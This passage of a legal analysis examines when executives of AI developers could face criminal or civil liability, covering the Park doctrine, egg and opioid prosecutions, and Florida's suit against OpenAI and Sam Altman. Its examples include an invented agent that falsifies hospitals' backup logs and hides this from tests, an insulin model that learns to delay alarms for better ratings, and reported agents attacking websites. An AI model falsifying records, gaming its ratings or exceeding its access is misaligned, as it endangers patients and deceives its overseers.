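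Delegation can support that defence, but it did not work for Park. The letter about Philadelphia had already warned him that his system could fail, and he kept relying on largely the same people in Baltimore. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents, but it could use the letter to rebut his claim that he had good reason to trust his subordinates. Burger also doubted that the company's size excused Park, because a president might be able to keep 16 warehouses free of obvious filth even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops.

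Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted the negligence standard he thought the majority had described, but objected that the jurors had never heard it. In his view, the judge had in effect told them to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. Burger did not respond to Stewart's reading of the standard, so later judges have had to decide whether the doctrine punishes carelessness or makes even a careful executive liable. The Act's history gives some support to the harsher view. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but Congress dropped the amendment before passing the bill.

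### DeCoster and the contaminated eggs

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, tests of the hens and barns sometimes found salmonella, and positive results became more frequent over the next four years. The company tested its eggs only once before July 2010, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought them. That test found no salmonella. Health officials estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. FDA inspectors then found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters at the farms. Investigators also learned that employees had falsified safety records and bribed a government inspector.

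Both DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. Their plea agreements stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison, out of a maximum of one year.

They appealed, arguing that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people for what their employees do. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), Judge Murphy (no relation to the earlier dissenter) replied that an executive convicted under *Park* is punished for his own failure to prevent the violation. The trial judge had found that the DeCosters "knew or should have known" about the risks and the need to test more eggs, so Murphy concluded that they had been negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result, but wrote separately that *Park* always requires negligence. Since Murphy needed Gruender's vote for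 a majority, the case is poor authority for imprisoning an executive who took reasonable care.

The third judge, Arlen Beam, would have thrown out the prison sentences. The government had accepted that nobody at Quality Egg knew the eggs were contaminated, and the federal egg-safety rule behind the charges took effect only in July 2010. When the FDA raised concerns in August, the company voluntarily recalled hundreds of millions of eggs. Beam relied on later Supreme Court cases that presume a crime requires a guilty mind even when the statute does not mention one. He also noted that neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison.

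The Eighth Circuit issued an order refusing to rehear *United States v. DeCoster*, though three other judges voted for a rehearing. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in May 2017.

### The Purdue executives and exclusion from health programmes

A conviction can harm an executive more than the sentence does. In 2007 three senior executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding because they had failed to stop employees from marketing the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than it was. They did not admit to committing or knowing about the fraud. None went to prison. Each received a $5,000 fine, three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, and together they gave up about $34.5 million in pay.

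Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007) called the case a significant escalation. Until then, the FDA had pursued this kind of charge only against executives who had received a warning or otherwise knew about the violation.

The health department then barred the three from federal health programmes for 20 years, later cut to 15 and then 12. These programmes will not pay for anything that an excluded person supplies, so few companies that depend on them can employ such a person. The executives argued that a crime with no mental element could not "relate to fraud", as the exclusion statute required. Judge Ginsburg (2012), in *Friedman v. Sebelius*, rejected the argument because the underlying conduct at Purdue was fraudulent, whoever had committed it. But he sent the case back because the department had not explained why it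 chose 12 years when the normal period for such a misdemeanour was three. According to Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion* (2012), the department had never before excluded anyone for more than ten years over a misdemeanour.

Friedman and DeCoster are in tension. In DeCoster, Murphy accepted a conviction without proof of knowledge partly because the penalty was small and she saw no further civil sanctions in the record. But the same misdemeanour could end the career of an executive at a medical company, who can be excluded from federal health programs. In Friedman, Ginsburg saw no serious constitutional problem with this, because exclusion is not a criminal punishment and the government may choose whom it does business with.

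### The Clean Water Act

Congress wrote the doctrine into the Clean Water Act, which lists "any responsible corporate officer" among the people prosecutors can charge for illegal pollution. But the Act's main crimes require at least negligence, and the felonies generally require knowledge. In United States v. Iverson (1998), a federal appeals court held that an officer is responsible if he has authority to control the activity that causes the pollution, even if he never uses that authority. Iverson's jury still had to find that he knew about the discharges, a requirement that Park's jury did not face.

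The Clean Water Act therefore shows that a law can hold responsible officers liable and still require proof of fault. A criminal law on AI could likewise make senior executives answerable for violations only if prosecutors prove that they acted carelessly or knowingly.

### Is prison fair without proof of knowledge?

The best argument for the doctrine is that executives of large companies can easily avoid learning of a danger, and it is hard to prove what they knew. In 1943, an appeals court upheld a three-month sentence for a company president who had shipped bad eggs. It reasoned that these offences can injure many people and that the law would be difficult or impossible to enforce if prosecutors had to prove guilty knowledge. Fining the company may not deter such offences. The congressional committee behind the 1938 Act complained that some manufacturers regarded fines as a "license fee"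 for an illegitimate business.

Opponents reply that prison is different from a fine. Ilya Shapiro of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported the DeCosters, told Bloomberg BNA that courts should demand "a high level of intent" before sending anyone to prison. But Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents people made ill by food, told the same publication that a three-month sentence was appropriate for an outbreak of that size.

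The DeCosters are a weak example for either side of the argument about blameless executives. They did not know that particular eggs were contaminated, but they knew about positive salmonella tests in the barns. They had eliminated salmonella at their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, and the same consultants recommended the same measures in Iowa. Beam's dissent would be much more persuasive if the DeCosters had fully carried out those measures in Iowa and salmonella had spread anyway.

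The same is true of an earlier case at Synthes, a medical-device company. Three former executives received five to nine months in prison over an illegal test of a bone cement, according to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011). Three patients treated with the product had died in surgery. The executives did not admit to knowingly breaking the law, but Beam pointed out that one of them had personally helped decide to run unauthorised trials on people.

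Prosecutors mostly choose cases in which the executive was involved or had been warned. In *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues (2018), who are defence lawyers, call the Justice Department's approach cautious but still want stronger protections. The FDA's published criteria for recommending these prosecutions include whether the violation was part of a pattern and whether the company ignored earlier warnings. Medmarc's *FDA Prosecution under the Park Doctrine* notes that the criteria are not binding. An executive who took every reasonable precaution is unlikely to be charged, but she would be relying on a prosecutor's judgement, as Frankfurter accepted in 1943.

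### Releasing an unsafe model is not such a crime

The doctrine only determines who is liable for an existing crime, and federal courts cannot create crimes that Congress has not enacted. As of early December 2026, no US statute appears to make it a crime simply to release an unsafe general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots. California and New York enforce their safety laws for large AI developers through civil penalties. Some people have proposed a new offence, but until legislators create one, the first of Burger's three elements is missing.

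The chief executive of Larkfield, the invented company whose AI agent falsified hospitals' backup logs, could have stopped the release, and patients died. But an agent that manages stored files is probably not a medical device, because Congress has excluded most software for hospital administration and data storage from the definition. If no other criminal statute covered the release, she would not be guilty under Park just because she had authority over it.

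### AI in medical devices, drugs and food

The law is different when AI is part of a product that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already regulates. Suppose a company sells AI software that sets insulin doses, and the FDA has cleared it as a medical device. During training, users gave the software lower ratings when its alarms woke them at night, so it learned to delay warnings about low blood sugar. Nobody at the company intended this. If the company had skipped tests that FDA rules required, or had promised immediate alarms in the labelling, the device could be adulterated or misbranded. The chief executive could then be guilty of a misdemeanour even if she had never heard about the delays. The prosecutor would still have to connect the software's behaviour to a violation of the Act.

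Hogan Lovells' *Strict liability in the age of AI* makes a similar argument about executives whose companies use AI to make food, drugs or devices. If an AI system at a drug factory passed contaminated batches, managers could be criminally liable even if they knew nothing about its decisions, much as the DeCosters did not know their eggs were contaminated. The legal reasoning is sound, but the article offers little evidence that prosecutors want to bring such a case. It relies on a 2024 speech in which a senior Justice Department official promised to seek longer sentences when criminals misuse AI, but an executive whose software malfunctions has not misused it.

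Executives at developers of general-purpose models would be harder to convict. If the insulin company had built its software on another firm's model, the insulin company would still control the testing, the labelling and the decision to sell. The model developer's executives could say that they had no authority over any of these. The Act also forbids causing a violation, and a prosecutor might argue that the developer had done so, but proof that the model was imperfect would not be enough.

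A fault that nobody could detect would test the impossibility defence. If every competent test had missed the delayed alarms, the insulin company's chief executive would argue that she could not have prevented a violation that nobody could find. The prosecutor would reply that she could have kept the device off the market. That argument is too broad, because it would defeat almost anyone who raised the defence. Burger wrote of the care that society "might reasonably expect", which suggests that a court should ask what a highly vigilant executive could have discovered. On Gruender's reading, reasonable care would be a complete defence. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

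Her defence would be much weaker if she had already been warned that the same testing team had missed a similar fault in another of the company's products. She would then be in Park's position after the letter about Philadelphia. She could still delegate the testing, but she could not claim that she had no reason to doubt it.

Prosecutors still charge individuals at device companies, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) counts several such criminal cases in 2025. Johnson's commentary *United States v. Winslow* cites the prosecutions of three top executives at Magellan Diagnostics as evidence that the government is still willing to rely on Park. The government also charged the chief regulatory officer of ExThera, another device company. Cooley's *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026) reads this as a shift beyond chief executives to the people directly responsible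 for the conduct. At an AI device company, that could be whoever decides which malfunctions to report to the FDA.

### The 2025 order against strict-liability crimes

President Trump's *Executive Order 14294*, signed on 9 May 2025, discourages prosecutions of this kind. It directs prosecutors to focus on people who knew that their conduct was unlawful, and tells agencies to consider civil or administrative penalties first for offences that require no guilty mind. The order does not apply to the enforcement of immigration law or of laws and regulations on national security or defence.

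It does not overrule Park, which interprets an Act of Congress, and a defendant cannot use it to get a charge dismissed. It defines the offences it covers as federal regulations that carry criminal penalties, so a charge based only on the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act itself may not be covered. But many violations of the Act do depend on a regulation, such as the egg-safety rule in DeCoster.

The order still appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and agencies have been carrying it out. The order told agencies to list their criminal regulatory offences and the mental state each one requires, and it strongly discourages prosecution for any offence not listed. The Department of Justice sent them guidance in November 2025. Zorn submitted the health department's list, *HHS Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026), on 8 May 2026. It contains 26 offences by HHS's count, including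 some that the FDA enforces. The Environmental Protection Agency published its list the same day and included offences under the Clean Water Act, according to Liskow & Lewis' *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses*.

Lawyers expected the order to change which cases prosecutors bring more than the law itself. Latham & Watkins (2025) thought its practical effects might be limited. Beveridge & Diamond's *What the New Executive Order on “Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations” Means* predicted fewer but more severe environmental prosecutions, focused on intentional misconduct. The ExThera case fits that pattern, since the government charged the person it considered directly responsible.

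An executive planning a release has little reason to rely on the order. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring a federal charge, so they could still charge a December 2026 violation in late 2031. By then another president will have been in office for almost three years and may have revoked the order.

### Ordinary crimes

Prosecutors can also use general criminal laws, such as manslaughter, which apply whatever the product. But they usually have to prove the executive's own state of mind. For reckless manslaughter, she must have known about a substantial risk of death and ignored it without good reason. In some states, an executive who didn't know of the risk can still be convicted of criminally negligent homicide if her failure to recognise it was far worse than ordinary carelessness.

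Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* reviews how these crimes might apply to AI developers and concludes that the current risk is probably low. The precedents it cites are discouraging for prosecutors. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona, a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. The backup driver, who had been streaming a television show, later pleaded guilty.

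Just Security's example of a successful prosecution over an unintended death is a dog attack case. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had threatened or attacked people and other animals about thirty times. She had ignored advice to muzzle them and knew she was too weak to control them. After they killed a neighbour, a jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter. California's Supreme Court held that this type of murder required her to know that she was endangering someone's life, but not to know that death was highly probable. The article infers that a developer would be at risk if it had received repeated, credible warnings about a specific danger and refused to use an obvious safeguard.

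Larkfield's chief executive might come close to that. If she released the agent unchanged after the head of safety had warned her about the false logs, a prosecutor could prove that she knew about the fault. The prosecutor would also have to prove that she realised patients might die, not just that hospitals would be inconvenienced, and that the false logs caused particular deaths. A written warning to her that patients could die would be the most important document in the case. If only an engineer had received that warning, it would be evidence only of what the engineer knew, and a prosecutor cannot add the engineer's knowledge to hers.

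Crimes that require intent are even harder to apply when a misaligned model causes the harm. The main federal hacking statute generally covers people who intentionally get into someone else's computer. An executive who approved a test without expecting the agents to attack another company lacked that intent. To be guilty of assisting a crime, a person must normally intend to help it succeed, so it is not enough that a developer knows in general that some customers will misuse a model. In August 2025, the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets, but added that the law is neutral between technologies. State prosecutors can take a different view, and Florida has opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI.

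Executives sometimes go to prison for safety violations that prosecutors prove were deliberate. In 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey Energy's former chief executive, of conspiring to wilfully violate mine-safety standards, and a judge later sentenced him to a year in prison. His conduct was a crime only because federal law set binding standards for mines. Prosecutors have far fewer such rules to apply to general-purpose AI models.

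For crimes that require knowledge, courts can treat an executive as knowing a fact if she believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. If Larkfield's chief executive told her staff to keep the test results from her because she expected them to be bad, prosecutors could use that instruction as evidence of what she knew.

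## Can victims and attorneys general sue executives directly?

A victim suing an executive for negligence must prove that the executive was personally careless, but not that the executive knew about the danger. An officer who commits, directs or authorises a wrongful act can owe damages for it even if she was doing her job, and the victim can also sue the company.

State attorneys general can also sue executives, often under consumer-protection statutes that require less proof than tort law. Florida, for example, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026.

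### The directors who ordered a resident's lights off

The leading California case concerns a resident of Village Green, a condominium development in Los Angeles. In 1980 she asked for better outdoor lighting after a run of burglaries, including one at her own home. When nothing happened, she installed lights herself. The board of the owners' association ordered her to remove them because they broke its rules. The new lights shared a circuit with the original ones, so she had to switch off both. An intruder then entered her unlit home and raped and robbed her.

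In Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association (1986), the California Supreme Court allowed Frances T. to sue the association's directors personally for negligence. Under the court's test, a director can be liable to an outsider if he specifically authorised, directed or took part in the harmful conduct. He can also be liable if he knew or should have known that a hazard under his control could injure the outsider, and carelessly failed to deal with it. In either case, the plaintiff must show that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently. The court was deciding only whether Frances T.'s complaint stated a valid claim, so it did not find that the directors had been negligent.

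The business judgment rule did not protect the directors because it does not apply to claims by outsiders. An exculpation clause would not protect them from such claims either.

Directors can therefore win a lawsuit brought by shareholders but lose one brought by an injured outsider over the same decision. Suppose the directors of Larkfield, the invented company whose AI agent falsified hospitals' backup logs, read the head of safety's warning and approved the release that afternoon. They might well win a derivative suit, because a shareholder would have to prove bad faith, but the family of a patient who died would have to prove only carelessness.

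Victims have a harder time suing executives in other states. In Leitch v. Hornsby (1996), the Texas Supreme Court threw out a judgment against two officers of a company whose employee had hurt his back lifting cable. The court held that providing safe equipment was the employer's duty and that the officers owed him no separate duty. In Texas, an executive who merely failed to order more tests of an AI model could similarly argue that the duty to test it was the developer's alone.

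### Taking part in a decision and holding office

Courts generally reject the argument that a chief executive took part in everything a company did because she had authority over it. Families and young users who sued Meta over harm to children also sued Mark Zuckerberg, alleging that he had directed the company to conceal the risks of its platforms. In November 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed those claims because the plaintiffs had not alleged specific enough facts about his own role. "Control of corporate activity alone is insufficient," she wrote. The claims against Meta continued.

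Zuckerberg's unusually complete control of his company was not enough to make him personally liable, so control alone should not be enough for any executive. A plaintiff needs to identify a particular decision, and preferably a document or witness connecting the executive to it. At Larkfield, the chief executive, who signed the release after reading the warning, and each director who voted for it took part in the decision. The finance chief outranks the head of safety but had no part in the release.

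The second half of the Frances T. test makes this distinction less clear, because a director can be liable for failing to act on a hazard. But the hazard must have been under her control, and she must have been in a position where she should have known about it. A Larkfield director who had received only clean test results would have a good defence.

### The test in consumer-protection cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sued individuals for deceptive business practices for decades, and federal courts have settled on a test that is easier to meet. Once the FTC has proved that the company broke the law, it can get an injunction against anyone who took part directly in the practice or had authority to control it. To make that person pay money, the FTC must also prove that he knew about the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to whether they were true, or suspected fraud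 and avoided finding out. It does not have to prove that he intended to cheat anyone.

Many of these cases involve small businesses whose owner ran the scheme, but executives of large companies can also be held personally liable. In September 2025 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that two senior Amazon executives would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved at trial in its case over how Amazon signed customers up for its Prime subscription. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion within days, so the jury never reached a verdict.

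An order against an individual can also apply to his work at another company. A data breach at Drizly, an alcohol-delivery business, exposed information about some 2.5 million people. The FTC's settlement did not require Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to pay anything, but it did require him to set up a security programme at certain companies he might run in future.

States differ in what they require to hold an individual liable. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to federal decisions, but a Florida appeals court held in KC Leisure v. Haber (2008) that the individual must have been a direct participant. Florida's penalties of up to $10,000 per violation apply only if the defendant knew or should have known his conduct was unfair or deceptive. That standard is close to negligence, and much easier to prove than the knowledge the FTC must show before an individual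 pays. California's courts look for personal participation and control, although the state's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties without proof that the defendant knew anything was wrong.

Attorneys general like these statutes because the penalties multiply with the number of violations and the state often doesn't have to prove that any particular person suffered a loss, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). If a Florida court counted one violation for each of a million ChatGPT users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. Courts have wide discretion to order much less, but a claim of that size is still a serious risk for an individual.

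Florida's act does not cover claims for personal injury or death, which is a serious gap for AI safety. The state can use the act against a false promise that a model is safe, but it needs other law to seek compensation for deaths the model caused.

### What Florida says Altman did

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County on 1 June, seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Attorney General James Uthmeier called it the first state-led lawsuit of its kind, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*.

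Some of Florida's allegations against Altman describe little more than his job. The state says that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and personally chose which features went into production. Without dates or examples, those statements resemble the claims about control that failed against Zuckerberg.

The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to Florida, OpenAI learned that Google was planning a release and moved its own launch to the day before. Florida says staff then had one week for safety tests that should have taken months, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety personnel who asked for more time. Florida connects the model to several people it describes, including Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety for GPT-4o, but acknowledged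 that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

If Florida can prove its allegation that Altman refused a specific request for more testing, it will have shown that he took part in the release. But the quoted evidence does not identify him as the person who refused. An employee described planning the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe, and the preparedness team admitted that testing had been "squeezed". Florida would also need to show that longer tests would probably have found the behaviour that hurt people. That behaviour emerged in long conversations, and a test for catastrophic risks might have missed it.

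Florida also says that Altman misled people inside OpenAI. In December 2022 he allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, though it had not approved some of them. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that lawyers had said a model needed no safety review, and the general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Florida takes much of this from a New Yorker article. If true, these allegations would be valuable to a shareholder or a board, but deceiving a board is not the same as deceiving a Florida customer. Florida could use them mainly to suggest that Altman knew what the safety process required and was willing to avoid it.

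Florida brings nine of its ten counts against Altman as well as the company.

| Claim | Counts | Altman sued? | What Florida must show about him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, including collecting young children's data | Four | Yes | Participation in the practice; for penalties, that he knew or should have known it was unfair or deceptive |
| Negligence and gross negligence | Two | Yes | Careless conduct of his own; for gross negligence, conscious disregard of the danger |
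| Strict liability for a defective design and for failing to warn | Two | Yes | That a chief executive can count as a maker or seller of the product |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | One | No | Not applicable |
| Public nuisance | One | Yes | That his own conduct helped to create the nuisance |

The strict-liability counts look weakest against him, because that rule is aimed at businesses that make or sell a product, and OpenAI's companies do both. The negligence counts fit the GPT-4o story best. The deception counts could rest partly on his own advertising, since Florida quotes him promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", though that quote is a boast about the model's abilities and doesn't promise that it is safe.

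### To federal court and back

OpenAI's first move was to transfer the case to federal court on 2 July 2026. It argued that the count about children's data depended on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. Florida called the transfer "preposterous", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The state had cited the federal act only as a standard for what is unfair under Florida law, and had said it was making no federal claim. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported that the state also asked for its legal costs.

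In September the federal court agreed with Florida and sent the case back to state court. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. The court did not address whether Altman is liable or whether a Florida court can make him appear. The ruling is still useful to other attorneys general because it suggests that they can base state claims on a federal safety standard and keep the case in state court, before a local jury.

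On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, keep minors off ChatGPT, and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and the ways it prolongs conversations. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the request as directed at Altman as well as the company. Uthmeier challenged Altman to support the injunction if he had meant what he said about slowing AI development.

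The motion brought misaligned models into a case that had mostly been about chatbot conversations. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. These incidents are good evidence that OpenAI could not reliably control its agents, but weaker evidence that it deceived Florida's consumers about ChatGPT, and the state has to connect them to the claims it brought. The state would also need evidence against Altman about his part in the tests or in the company's assurances about them.

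An injunction against OpenAI would bind its officers, including Altman, while they act for the company. An order against Altman personally could still apply if he left for another AI company, as the Drizly order did for Rellas.

A criminal inquiry, which began in April 2026 according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, is running alongside the lawsuit. In a 1 June news release, the Florida Attorney General's Office said the inquiry was continuing and that prosecutors had opened it after reading conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner. Ikner is accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured several others. The announced target is OpenAI, but an executive who fears charges can refuse to answer questions in the civil case, a right the company does not have. Civil courts can sometimes let a jury treat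 an individual's silence as evidence against that person.

### The families who sued executives by name

Private plaintiffs had sued Altman before Florida did. Matthew and Maria Raine filed Raine v. OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their sixteen-year-old son Adam killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that Altman, whom they sued personally, had rushed GPT-4o to market over safety objections. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, blaming Adam's misuse of the product and pointing out that ChatGPT had told him more than a hundred times to seek help. The claims against Altman were still unproven at that point.

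In the same month, lawyers filed seven more suits in California against OpenAI and Altman, over four suicides and three cases of psychological harm. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued in December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her and that Altman had personally overridden safety objections. Adams was not the user, so her estate's case is closer to one about a misaligned model that injures strangers. Several of these plaintiffs make the same accusation about GPT-4o's launch, but they mostly rely on the same press reports, so the repetition does not strengthen the evidence. A court would want testimony from someone who heard Altman reject the safety objections.

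In April 2026, Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for urgent restrictions on OpenAI and Altman (Doe, 2026, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*). She also asked for faster access to evidence, which is often what a plaintiff suing an individual needs most.

Victims of the Florida State shooting made different choices about whether to sue Altman. Madison Askins, who was wounded, and Elizabeth Mall each sued him and six OpenAI entities in the same federal court (Askins, in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*; Mall, in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*). Vandana Joshi, who represents the estate of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued eleven OpenAI-related entities and the accused gunman, but not Altman (Joshi, in *Complaint*). If OpenAI is liable, it can pay her without Altman's help, and she doesn't have to prove what he did.

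Garcia v. Character Technologies progressed furthest. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with a chatbot. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence of their ties to the state instead of dismissing them immediately. In January 2026 the companies and both founders agreed to settle her case and several others, so no trial established whether either founder had done anything wrong.

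### Why California and four nonprofits left executives out

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Its complaint named only corporate entities, although Altman lives in California and runs the company from there, so the state could establish jurisdiction over him more easily than Florida could.

That month four nonprofit groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI subsidiaries in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* says the companies "must be stopped" because nobody has a reliable way to control their systems. The groups did not sue any of the executives they quote at length, including Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic's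 Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

Neither set of plaintiffs has to explain why it didn't name executives, but the choice is sensible given the relief they want. The nonprofits want an injunction, and an injunction against a company also binds the people who act for it. California's Unfair Competition Law does not let private plaintiffs recover damages. Naming Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg would have gained very little and added four more sets of lawyers and a dispute about each man's conduct.

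Attorneys general can seek penalties, so California had more to gain. But its complaint alleges that OpenAI overlooked signs of escaped agents during testing, and the chief executive probably wasn't the one who overlooked them. If internal documents show that Altman or another executive knew, California could ask to add that person as a defendant later. The state also has a continuing agreement with OpenAI about safety reviews, and may care more about changing the company than punishing its leader.

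New Mexico's case against Meta suggests that a state can win large sums from a company without holding its chief executive liable. The state originally sued Zuckerberg too, but a judge dropped him from the case in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that New Mexico has since won a jury penalty of $375 million and an order for another $567 million to address a public nuisance.

### Reaching an executive in another state

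A state's courts can hear a claim against someone who lives elsewhere only if that person has enough connection with the state. The Supreme Court held in Calder v. Jones (1984) that employees' contacts with a state "are not to be judged according to their employer's activities there". ChatGPT's millions of users in Florida give the state's courts a strong basis for jurisdiction over OpenAI, but don't automatically give them jurisdiction over Altman.

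In Florida, victims can also have trouble suing an executive who works in another state. In Doe v. Thompson (1993), the victim of an assault at a Florida 7-Eleven sued the president of the Texas company behind the chain. The Florida Supreme Court held that Florida courts could not hear a case against him based on decisions he had made in Texas purely in his corporate role. It left an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct.

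Florida's decision to omit Altman from the fraud count is surprising, because that exception made fraud the most obvious way around Doe v. Thompson. The state relies instead on allegations that he took part in deceptive practices, acted wilfully, and personally approved conduct aimed at Florida. His lawyers can reply that he made decisions in San Francisco for the whole world. If a judge agrees, Altman will be dismissed from the Florida case without a ruling on whether he overruled the safety team.

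Plaintiffs can avoid the jurisdiction problem by suing an executive in the state where the executive lives. California courts have jurisdiction over Altman wherever the victim lives, which is one advantage the Raines and Adams's estate have over Florida. If Larkfield's agent had disrupted forty hospitals in fifteen states, families could all sue the chief executive in her home state. The attorneys general of those fifteen states would have more trouble, because each would normally want to sue in their own state's courts.

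### Harm caused by a user or a model

In most of the chatbot cases, a person committed the final harmful act. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI wants one of the Florida State suits dismissed, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Companies also argue that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. A widow suing over the shooting has told the court that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In Garcia, Judge Conway was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage.

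A deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, but it may not if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In Frances T., the directors had never met the intruder, but they had been warned about burglaries and had ordered the lights off.

This part of the case is easier for the victim when the harm comes from a misaligned model. No gunman or other human wrongdoer intervened between Larkfield's release and the loss of the backups, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person whose free choice relieves its maker of responsibility. The chief executive would instead argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If she had read that the agent falsified logs in 30 of 1,000 tests, she would struggle to make that argument about a false log in a hospital. She would probably win if the agent had hidden this behaviour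 from every test and then done something nobody had imagined. Her general statements that AI might be catastrophic would show that she took the technology seriously, but not that she should have expected this failure.

Each family would also have to show that missing records contributed to a particular death, and some of those patients would have died anyway. Hospital staff might share the blame because they never tried to restore a backup. Hospitals that lost only money would have a harder time winning than the families, because negligence law seldom compensates strangers for purely financial loss, and California courts have mostly limited officers' personal liability for negligence to physical injuries.

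### Proving what the executive did

As in a derivative suit, most of the evidence is inside the company. Florida had a magazine article, former employees' public statements and testimony from Musk's trial against OpenAI. Few companies have had so much of their internal history made public, so victims of a lesser-known developer would start with far less evidence.

Suing an executive can make evidence easier to get. Many courts protect top executives from being questioned under oath if someone more junior knows the facts, and Florida adopted a version of this rule for companies in 2021. An executive who is sued over her own decision will find it much harder to claim that she knows nothing useful. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to name a chief executive even if they expect to collect all the money from the company, so judges have reason to be sceptical of vague allegations.

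If a release injured thousands of people, the evidence about the executive's conduct would be largely the same in every case. If one family proved at trial that Larkfield's chief executive had carelessly approved the agent, a court might let later plaintiffs rely on that finding and prove only causation and damages. She would therefore have a strong incentive to settle before the first verdict, as Character Technologies' founders did.

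## Who pays in the end?

When executives settle, their company or its insurer usually pays. Delaware law allows a company's charter to rule out some claims for damages, the company to pay many of the remaining costs, and an insurer to pay much of what the company is not allowed to pay.

### Exculpation

After Smith v. Van Gorkom, Delaware's legislature authorised exculpation clauses. Section 102(b)(7) of the state's *General Corporation Law* lets a company's charter remove directors' liability to pay damages to the company or its shareholders. A clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts "not in good faith", intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, improper personal benefits or unlawful dividends, so it mostly protects directors from claims of carelessness, including gross negligence. Shareholders can still seek an injunction, and a clause adopted after an accident does not cover what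 directors did before its adoption.

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) reports that virtually every listed Delaware company has such a clause. Alphabet, Anthropic and Meta are all listed Delaware companies, so their charters probably have one.

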